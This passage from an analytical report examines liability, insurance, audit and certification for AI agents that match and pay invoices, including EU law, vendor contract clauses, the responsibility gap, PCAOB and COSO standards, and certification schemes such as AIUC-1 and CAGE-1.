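The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI systems, and makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defects, even without proof of negligence. A vendor remains liable for defects that its own updates introduce. A court can sometimes presume a defect or its effects if the technology is too complex for a claimant to prove them.

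The directive would do very little for the invoice company or its suppliers. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. The directive excludes property used exclusively for work, data used professionally, and purely financial losses such as a duplicate payment. An agent that deleted someone's family photographs could lead to a claim, but the PocketOS deletion could not have led to one for the company's own business data. US courts generally don't allow product liability claims for purely financial loss either.

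The European Commission also proposed a directive to make negligence easier to prove in cases involving AI, but withdrew the proposal in 2025. Claims by businesses therefore still depend mostly on contracts and national law.

The EU's AI Act requires deployers of "high-risk" systems to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for these duties, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for most business uses. Matching and paying invoices is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the date makes little difference to the invoice company. Scoring the creditworthiness of individual customers is on the list, so a company that also gave its agent that task would take on all these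 duties.

The Act also doesn't give victims a right to compensation. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that the Munich court treated complaints to a regulator under the Act as an addition to ordinary civil claims. In a civil claim, though, a deployer that had ignored its duties under the Act would have trouble persuading the court that it had been careful.

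### From the company to the vendor to the insurer

Suppose a vendor's update makes the invoice agent pay 100 invoices of $1,200 each twice. Suppliers return $80,000 of the $120,000 overpaid. The remaining $40,000 is with suppliers that have gone bankrupt or dispute the refund. Finding the affected invoices costs another $28,000, so the company loses $68,000.

Its first source of compensation is the vendor, and the contract determines how much of the loss it can recover. Software contracts commonly contain four relevant kinds of clause:

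- A disclaimer states that the vendor doesn't guarantee accurate output. If it holds, the company may have no claim at all unless the vendor broke another promise, such as giving notice of updates.
- An exclusion of indirect losses could remove the $28,000 search, although the company would argue that the search was a direct result of the fault.
- A liability cap limits the total, often to the fees for the previous 12 months. If the agent costs $30,000 a year, the vendor pays at most $30,000.
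- An indemnity is a promise to cover certain claims by outsiders. AI vendors often offer one for copyright claims, which is no help with a duplicate payment.

These clauses aren't always enforceable. German law, for example, restricts how far a company can limit its liability in standard terms, even towards another business. But a buyer does better to negotiate before signing than to rely on a clause being unenforceable. For an agent that moves $12 million a month, a cap of $30,000 is about 0.25% of its monthly payments. The buyer could ask for a higher cap on payment errors, notice before each update and access to the traces it would need to prove a fault. A small customer of a large vendor may get none of these, and should then give the agent less authority.

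Insurance might cover some of the rest, but most business policies were written with other losses in mind:

| Policy | What it usually covers | The 100 duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injury, property damage and defamation claims | Not covered |
| Crime | Theft and fraud | Not covered, because nobody stole anything |
| Cyber | Attacks, data breaches and some system failures | Usually not covered |
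| Professional liability | Clients' claims about the company's services | Covered only if it processes invoices for clients |
| AI performance | An AI system doing worse than agreed | Possibly covered |

Insurers have also begun to exclude AI explicitly. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wording many US insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for policies covering directors and professional services, which could apply to almost any use of AI. If its policy included the Verisk clauses, the invoice company would lose cover for a defamation suit from a supplier its agent had called a fraud. Its cover for a bill the agent paid twice wouldn't change, since general liability insurance didn't cover that anyway.

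Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, the start-up Armilla launched a policy, sold through the Lloyd's of London market, that pays when a system's performance falls below the level measured at the outset. A single error doesn't trigger a payment. If the company and its insurer agreed on an error rate of 1%, the company would still bear the cost of the usual 100 wrong invoices a month, and the insurer would pay only if errors clearly rose above that rate. Another start-up, AIUC, insures agents that have passed an audit against its own standard.

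Suppose the company has an AI performance policy that covers both the lost payments and the search, with the first $25,000 at the company's own expense. The $68,000 could then fall in four ways:

| Vendor contract | AI performance policy | Vendor pays | Insurer pays | Company bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim succeeds, up to the cap | Yes | $30,000 | $13,000 | $25,000 |
| Disclaimer defeats the claim | Yes | $0 | $43,000 | $25,000 |
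| Claim succeeds, up to the cap | No | $30,000 | $0 | $38,000 |
| Disclaimer defeats the claim | No | $0 | $0 | $68,000 |

With the policy, the company bears $25,000 of the loss whether or not the vendor pays, so the vendor's cap mainly affects the insurer. An insurer that pays a claim can normally take over the company's rights against the vendor. It may charge more or refuse cover if the company has signed those rights away. Without the policy, the company bears more than half of the loss even when the vendor is clearly at fault.

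### The responsibility gap

In the 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias asked whether anyone deserves blame for what a learning machine does, which is a separate question from who pays for the loss. Matthias argued that people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew enough about what was happening and had enough control to change it. A machine that learns while it operates changes the rules by which it acts, so its maker can't predict what it will do after it has learned. Its operator can't follow or override each step. If neither had enough control, blaming either would be unjust.

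An invoice agent that stores its own lessons comes close to what Matthias had in mind, because no engineer wrote its mistaken rule about the carton supplier's duplicates and no clerk approved it. His argument is weaker for an agent whose model and instructions stay fixed between releases, because the company can test that agent before using it, even though nobody can explain every output.

A common reply is that responsibility lies in the choice to deploy the agent. If the agent processes 10,000 invoices a month with a 1% error rate, the company can't predict which ones will be wrong, but it knows that about 100 will be. Someone chose to accept those errors in return for lower costs. Dog owners can't predict every bite either, but few people would say that this leaves nobody responsible. The Hamm court reasoned similarly, holding that although no human had decided on the chatbot's individual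 answers, the company had decided to use the chatbot.

This reply works well for errors of a known kind, but it is less convincing when the agent does something no sensible person would have tested for, or when the vendor changes the model overnight to a version the deployer never chose. Responsibility can also be divided among a vendor, an engineer, an executive and a head of accounts payable, each of whom made a small and fairly reasonable decision, so that each bears very little of it.

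Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci clarified the dispute in 2021 by separating several responsibility gaps that people often confuse. One concerns culpability, or who deserves blame or punishment. Others concern who must explain what happened and who must prevent it from happening again. A company can close the last two by naming an owner and keeping good records, as long as the owner has real control. Civil law can also make someone pay without deciding that they deserve blame. The remaining gap is mainly in punishment, and Ohm's point about intent is a practical example. This gap hardly matters for a $1,200 duplicate, because the supplier and the company want their money and don't care about punishing anyone. It would matter a great deal if an agent did something that people normally go to prison for.

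### Strict liability for deployers

Under strict liability, a deployer would pay for the harm its agent caused, no matter how careful the deployer had been. Victims wouldn't have to prove what went wrong inside a system they can't examine, and the company that profits from the agent would bear the losses it causes. The European Parliament proposed such a rule in 2020 for operators of high-risk AI systems, but the EU never adopted it.

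The liability rule also affects how much companies use their agents. Suppose an agent saves a company $8,000 a month compared with clerks but causes suppliers $10,000 a month in losses that they can't recover. An extra check would cost $5,000 a month and reduce those losses to $4,000. Since the check prevents $6,000 of harm for $5,000, a court would probably find the company negligent if it didn't run it. With the check, the company still gains $3,000 a month and suppliers lose $4,000, so together they are $1,000 worse off than with clerks. If the company is liable only for negligence, it keeps using the agent because it doesn't have to cover the suppliers' remaining losses. If it is strictly liable, it pays the $4,000 and has reason to go back to clerks or find a better agent.

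That example unrealistically assumes that clerks cause suppliers no losses. If clerks cause $2,000 of losses that the company doesn't have to pay for, the agent with its check costs $1,000 less than clerks when everyone's costs are counted. But strict liability for AI alone would still make the agent cost the company $1,000 a month more than clerks, so the company would choose the worse option. This is a serious objection to a special rule for AI. Schneier's proposal avoids much of the problem because it would hold a company to the same standard whether a person or a program did the work. A court would then have to decide whether a careful clerk would have avoided the agent's mistake, which is often easy for an invoice but hard for work that no clerk could do.

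Strict liability also requires someone to decide who counts as the deployer. If the vendor controls the model and updates it without asking the deployer, making only the deployer pay gives the vendor little reason to test its updates, unless the contract passes the cost back to the vendor, which liability caps usually prevent. A rule that let victims claim from either company, and let the two divide the cost by fault, would give both a reason to prevent errors but would lead to more lawsuits between them.

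### Legal personality for the agent

A more radical proposal is to make the agent itself a legal person. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons". Supporters point out that companies are legal persons even though they have no minds. An AI agent with its own funds and insurance could sign contracts and pay for its mistakes, and victims would have one obvious defendant.

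More than 150 experts objected to the idea in an open letter in 2018, and the EU did not take it up. Some US states have since ruled it out by law, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024. The main worry is that companies would use the agent to limit their own liability. Suppose the invoice company gives its agent a fund of $10,000, and the agent then causes a supplier a loss of $40,000. The supplier could collect only $10,000, although the company might have owed the full $40,000 under present law. The California committee's analysis of AB 316 quotes a similar warning from the legal scholar Michael Duffy about letting those who profit from AI avoid liability for its consequences.

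Legislators could require the agent to carry enough insurance, but they could equally require the deployer to buy it, without making the agent a legal person. The comparison with companies is also imperfect, because a company's managers can go to prison or lose their jobs, which gives them reasons to keep it within the law. An agent with its own money has no comparable reason to obey the law, and whoever supplied the money would bear any fine.

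The case for legal personality is stronger where no deployer can be found, for instance if someone released an agent anonymously and it paid for its own computing from a cryptocurrency account. Victims would then have nobody else to sue. Even so, a court would only need the power to seize the account. Maritime law has long allowed creditors to bring a claim against a ship and force its sale when the owner is out of reach, without giving the ship any rights.

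## What auditors and certifiers can attest about an agent

An insurer deciding whether to cover the invoice agent, or a bank deciding whether to lend to the company, may want more than the company's word that the agent works. Either can ask for a report or certificate from an independent party, but most kinds include no conclusion about how often the agent is wrong.

### What each report concludes

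| Form | Who issues it | What they conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit report | The company's own auditors, for its board | Whether the controls around the agent work |
| Audit of controls over financial reporting | An outside accounting firm | Whether the company's controls, taken together, were effective at year-end |
| SOC 1 or ISAE 3402 report | An accounting firm that the vendor hires | Whether the vendor's controls that affect its clients' accounts are sound |
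| SOC 2 report | An accounting firm that the vendor hires | Whether the vendor's controls over security, and other subjects it selects, are sound |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body | Whether an organisation's system for managing its AI meets the standard |
| AIUC-1 certificate | AIUC, with an auditor it has accredited | Whether a particular agent passed AIUC's tests and has the required controls |

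Internal auditors can look at anything in the company, including the agent's traces, and can redo the agent's work on as many invoices as they like. They are independent of the payables department but not of the company, so an insurer may discount their report. Outside auditors can use some of the internal auditors' work. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US rule for auditing a listed company's controls over financial reporting, how much they can use depends on the competence and objectivity of the person who did it. They can't use the work of someone with little objectivity, however skilled, which would rule out tests by the engineer who configured the agent.

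The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US-listed companies. Its rule requires auditors to obtain "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence, about a company's controls as a whole. They don't have to give an opinion on any single control or search for minor problems, so a company could receive a clean opinion even if its agent made five mistakes a day.

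System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports save each client's auditor from inspecting the same vendor. SOC 1 covers controls relevant to clients' accounts, and ISAE 3402 is the international standard for similar reports. The CAQ, an association of US audit firms, lists the subjects of SOC 2 as security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy (CAQ, 2022). Processing integrity, which includes accuracy, is the most relevant to wrong payments, but vendors can leave it out of their reports.

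A "type 1" report describes the vendor's controls and assesses their design on one date. A "type 2" report also gives the results of testing those controls over a period, and the PCAOB accepts only this type as evidence that they operated effectively. The client's auditor still has to check which dates the report covers. If it covers January to September and the vendor replaced its model in November, the auditor has to consider what changed and may need further evidence. Some reports also assume that clients run certain checks, so the auditor has to find out whether this client does.

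ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, including policies, responsibilities and risk assessment. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), sets requirements for the bodies that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates.

AIUC, the start-up that insures agents audited against its own standard, launched AIUC-1 in 2025. The standard has more than 50 controls in six areas, including security, reliability and accountability, according to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. AIUC runs the technical tests, while an accredited firm collects other evidence and writes the report. Sensiba, one of these firms, says auditors review the agent's production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent must be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts, inputs written to make it misbehave. A certificate lasts 12 months, but it stays valid only if the agent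 undergoes new technical tests at least every three months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*.

### A well-managed agent can still be wrong

Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, notes that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the management system and not the agent's behaviour. The vendor of the invoice reader could be certified, with clear policies, a named owner for every component and a careful procedure for updates, and still release a version that reads a 3 as an 8. Good management should help the vendor find the fault sooner, but a buyer can't use it to work out an error rate.

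AIUC-1 comes closer because it includes testing of the agent itself. It requires outside experts to check for invented output at least every three months, according to the copy of the requirement on myctrl.tools, *Third-party testing for hallucinations*. But resisting attacks and reading invoices are different abilities, so an agent could refuse all of 5,000 malicious prompts and still misread 1% of ordinary scans.

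Evidence about errors has to come from the agent's work on realistic cases. AI Verify Foundation (2025) describes tests of a chatbot that answers questions about road rules. Testers first asked questions that were covered in its reference document, and scored the answers for accuracy and correct citation. They then asked related questions that the document covered partly or not at all, and finally tried to provoke harmful answers. For the invoice agent, the equivalent tests would use ordinary invoices, unfamiliar layouts and forged bills.

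An accounting firm could attest to a company's claim about its agent's results, such as that version 4.2 processed fewer than 1% of October's invoices wrongly. The company and the firm would first have to agree on what "wrongly" means, since a payment can reach the right supplier and still break company policy. No standard definition exists. Reid and colleagues note that researchers often don't agree on how to describe single-agent failures or measure how often they occur.

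A simpler option is an agreed-upon-procedures engagement, in which the firm carries out specified tests and reports the results without an overall conclusion. For example, it might re-perform the agent's work on 299 randomly chosen invoices and report that 2 were wrong. This isn't strictly assurance, but an insurer would learn more about the error rate from it than from what any report in the table normally contains.

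For very rare errors, even this doesn't work. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues that when people need very high confidence, testing alone is insufficient and they must also thoroughly understand the system's design and operation. An insurer that wants to know that fewer than one payment in 100,000 goes to a fraudster would need to see about 300,000 payments without a single case. That is 30 months of the agent's work, and the vendor would probably have replaced the model by then. The insurer would learn more from confirming that the agent's account has no permission to change bank details.

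### Two tests for a control that never varies

Auditors often test an automated control only once or twice. The consulting firm Protiviti (2022) describes how to test the three-way match in the accounting software SAP. The tester simulates the step with one case that should pass, such as an invoice at the order price, and one that should be blocked, such as an invoice 5% over it. A program that handles both cases correctly once will handle the same two cases correctly again.

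*AS 2201* goes further and lets the auditor skip the test in later years, an approach called benchmarking. The PCAOB reasons that a fully automated control generally doesn't break down through human failure. Once the auditor has tested the control and established a baseline, the company's general controls over program changes, access and computer operations must still be effective, and the auditor must verify that the automated control hasn't changed. The rule sets no expiry date for a baseline, though SAPinsider's *Develop an Effective SAP Automated Controls Benchmarking Strategy* mentions three years.

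Testing an agent twice on the same type of case can't reliably distinguish a good agent from a bad one, because an agent built on a language model doesn't repeat itself exactly. An agent that gets 10% of these cases wrong will still pass both tests 81% of the time, while one that gets 1% wrong will pass both 98% of the time.

The auditor could treat the agent more like a clerk and test a sample of its work. For a control that people perform many times a day, auditors commonly test between 25 and 60 cases. An agent with a 1% error rate would get through 60 cases without a mistake 55% of the time. Sixty cases without a mistake show only that the error rate is below about 4.9%, with 95% confidence. That may be enough for an auditor who has other evidence.

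Verifying that the agent hasn't changed is harder still. For ordinary software, the auditor can look up when someone last compiled the program, but the PCAOB warns that even an unchanged program may depend on tables and settings, such as interest rates. An invoice agent depends on its prompt, the written procedure, its stored memory and a model that the vendor may alter without notice.

Each significant update in effect creates a new control to test. If the vendor updates the model every quarter, an auditor who wants to rely on the agent for the whole year has to test four versions at 60 cases each, or 240 cases in total. The opinion on controls requires less testing because it applies to year-end, so the auditor needs evidence only from a sufficient period before then. An update in early December makes testing harder but still feasible, since the agent processes 500 invoices a day and there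 will soon be enough to test.

Benchmarking still works for the fixed programs around the agent because they behave the same way every time. These include the $850 limit on unapproved payments, the block on changing bank details and the separate check of the 0.5% price tolerance. A company that wants a cheaper audit should have its auditor rely on these controls as far as possible. They won't catch a misread invoice number that looks normal, so the auditor still has to test some of the agent's own work.

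### When management relies on the agent

How much evidence the company needs also depends on whether it relies on the agent, as COSO uses the term. Management relies on the agent if it approves a posting based only on the agent's match, but not if someone repeats the matching for all the items or a sample of them and documents the review.

If a company relies on an agent as a control over financial reporting, COSO expects the same standard of evidence as for any other such control. The company has to record the prompt, configuration and model version, justify its choice of sample, show how staff resolved exceptions, and keep enough evidence to support the control's design and operation.

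The invoice company relies on the agent for the 7,500 smaller payments if it has no other control over them. For the 2,500 larger ones, it relies on the agent only when a clerk reads "matched" and clicks "approve" without opening the order and the receipt.

COSO sets no minimum size for the phrase "or a sample", so a controller who repeated 10 of the month's 10,000 matches could call that non-reliance and keep less evidence. But if all 10 were correct, the controller could conclude only that fewer than about 26% of the matches are wrong. The auditor should check the sample size before accepting the claim of non-reliance.

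COSO lists five ways to validate an AI's work and lets the company choose how to combine them: human review, tests on prepared cases, comparison with other models or fixed programs, continuous monitoring for anomalies, and third-party review. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* stresses monitoring, because the results of a one-time test soon go out of date. It also advises management to agree early with its auditors on what evidence will be sufficient. This is sensible because an auditor who arrives in January can't examine the prompt the agent used the previous March unless somebody saved it.

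### What the FRC lets audit firms trade off

Audit firms face the same problem with the AI tools they use in audits. The FRC's March 2026 guidance describes four ways for a firm to gain confidence in a tool's output: good design, certification, staff training with rules for use, and human review. "Certification" means the firm's own process for approving a tool for a particular use, not a certificate from an outside body.

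The FRC's main point is that safeguards can partly replace one another. If a tool consistently does well in tests and the staff know how to use it, they may need to review its output less. If staff write their own prompts, the firm's central tests show less about how the tool will perform, so more review may be appropriate. A firm that can't examine the model's training data may choose to test the outputs more.

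Two worked examples show how this affects the number of errors a firm can accept. In one, a tool summarises a client's board minutes, and the auditor still has to read the minutes, so the firm can approve the tool with more errors than it would accept if nobody read them. In the other, a tool scores contracts for risk and selects those that auditors will examine. Nobody reviews each score, so the firm depends much more on its tests of the tool.

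The same reasoning applies to an invoice agent. If 1% of payments are wrong and reviewers catch 70% of those, 0.3% remain wrong. A worse agent, with 3% wrong, would leave the same share if reviewers caught 90%. But a company can rely on better review to offset a worse agent only if it has measured what share of errors its reviewers catch. Beck and colleagues' participants caught just 31% of the figures that broke written rules. At that rate, the worse agent would leave about 2.1% of payments wrong, seven times as many as planned.

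The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) states that the human auditor is always accountable and that the guidance doesn't change this. An auditor who misses a material error can't blame an AI tool or the team that approved it.

### Is a 1% error rate a material weakness?

The PCAOB grades problems with a company's controls by severity. A deficiency exists when a control's design or operation doesn't allow staff to prevent or detect misstatements in time. A material weakness is a deficiency, or a combination of them, that leaves a reasonable possibility that the controls will miss a material misstatement (one large enough to matter to investors). A significant deficiency is less severe than a material weakness but still deserves the attention of those who oversee financial reporting. A single material weakness forces the auditor to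 give an adverse opinion on the company's controls, even if the accounts are correct.

A control can be effective without working every time, so one wrong payment is weak evidence that it is ineffective. The auditor has to assess how likely errors are to get past all the controls combined, and how large the resulting misstatement could be.

Suppose the invoice company earns $20 million a year before tax and its auditor treats $1 million, or 5% of that, as material. The agent processes $144 million of invoices a year. With 1% of them wrong, errors are certain, so the grade depends on their size and on compensating controls, which are other controls that catch what the agent misses. Suppose clerks compare the ledger with suppliers' statements every month and correct 75% of the errors by value:

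| Typical misstatement per wrong invoice | No compensating control | Monthly comparison corrects 75% |
|---|---|---|
| The full amount | $1.44 million: material weakness | $360,000: deficiency, possibly significant |
| A tenth of the amount | $144,000: deficiency, possibly significant | $36,000: minor deficiency at most |

On these assumptions, the 1% error rate is a deficiency but not a material weakness, if the monthly comparison works. The auditor has to test the comparison directly, because the PCAOB doesn't allow auditors to infer from the absence of misstatements that a control works. The comparison must also be precise enough, so a review in which a manager investigates only when annual spending is $2 million off budget would not count.

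The uncertainty in the error rate could change the answer. If the company bases its 1% on 3 errors in 299 invoices, the true rate could be as high as 2.9%. The misstatement could then reach $4.2 million before the monthly comparison and just over $1 million after it, which would be material. With 12 errors in 1,196 invoices, the upper limit on the misstatement after the comparison falls to roughly $630,000. The larger sample costs about $5,400 more in clerks' time, a small expense if it settles whether there is a material weakness.

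The auditor shouldn't assume that overpayments and missed invoices cancel out in the accounts, since one faulty instruction can push thousands of errors in the same direction. A bad update could also raise the error rate. If it rose to 5%, about $150,000 in errors would get past the monthly comparison each month, and the total would pass $1 million in the seventh month. But a monthly sample of 299 would contain about 15 errors, so the company should notice long before then.

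Some costly errors barely affect the grade. The mistyped price tolerance cost the company $48,000 a month, but the accounts recorded those costs correctly, because the company did pay the higher prices. The auditor would still take an interest, since controls over financial reporting include keeping spending within what management has authorised. An agent that has never made an error can also have a serious deficiency. If it could change suppliers' bank details and pay any amount without approval, the auditor would have to consider what could go wrong, even if nothing had yet.

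### CAGE-1 and the $75,000 payment

Researchers and consultants have proposed schemes specifically for business agents. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) scores an agent on 12 dimensions, including authority, tool safety, human oversight and behaviour when something fails. Each score runs from 0, where the behaviour is uncontrolled, to 4, where the company enforces and monitors it, keeps evidence and can replay what happened. Under this scheme, an agent should score at least 3 before launch on every dimension that is high-risk for its work.

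In the main example, an agent receives a request to pay a supplier $75,000. Company policy requires finance approval for payments above $50,000, and nobody has approved this one. The agent may prepare the payment, but the system must hold it, send it to an approver and record the policy, the requester's authority and the decision. The evaluator then adds the approval and replays the request, which should now go through. This tests a fixed limit well, and an auditor could use it almost unchanged.

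Nobody appears to have tested the scheme in use. Sure proposes validating it on three to five agents but reports no results. In Sure's hypothetical case, the finance agent's scores rise from 1 or 2 to 4 on six dimensions once the controls are in place. These scores are illustrations, although the table presents them with a column headed "Observed difference". Sure also acknowledges that the scheme isn't a certification.

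Even a validated version of CAGE-1 would mainly measure control over an agent. The agent that read 7731 as 7781 could score 4 for authority, because a clerk approved the payment, and 4 for audit, because the trace was complete. A company that used CAGE-1 would still need to measure how often its agent is wrong.

### Do certificates comfort more than they inform?

Critics of certification argue that it reassures buyers without telling them much, and Zeltser makes this case against AIUC-1. The standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to certify and with which tools and data. The vendor also chooses its auditor, and audit firms that compete for repeat business have a reason not to be too strict. AIUC itself writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Zeltser sees a similar conflict of interest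 in credit rating, where the issuer of a bond pays for its own grade. Partly for that reason, many risky bonds had grades that were far too high in the years before the crash of 2008.

AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money when a certified agent causes a loss. That is a better safeguard than most certifiers have. But it is weaker if AIUC passes much of the risk on to other insurers, or if losses arrive too late to influence a young company that needs customers now. It also works mainly for losses large enough to lead to a claim. If an agent steadily got 1% of invoices wrong, the business using it would lose money every month, but the insurer would pay nothing.

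Another reply is that preparing for a certificate improves the agent, however buyers interpret the result. Schellman, the first accredited AIUC-1 auditor, describes a process of about four to eight weeks in which AIUC's team finds gaps, helps the vendor close them and then runs the technical tests. Vendors probably fix real problems this way. However, AIUC then tests work it helped to do, which independence rules for accounting firms are meant to prevent.

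The critics are right about certificates when buyers look only at the logo. The reports behind the certificates can be more useful, and AIUC-1 at least requires repeated testing of the agent. Comparing losses from certified and uncertified agents would be stronger evidence, but the standard is too new for much of this data to exist. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly test results. A certificate for the vendor's customer-service chatbot, or for an invoice agent running on last year's model, doesn't cover the agent that the company is about to connect to its bank account.
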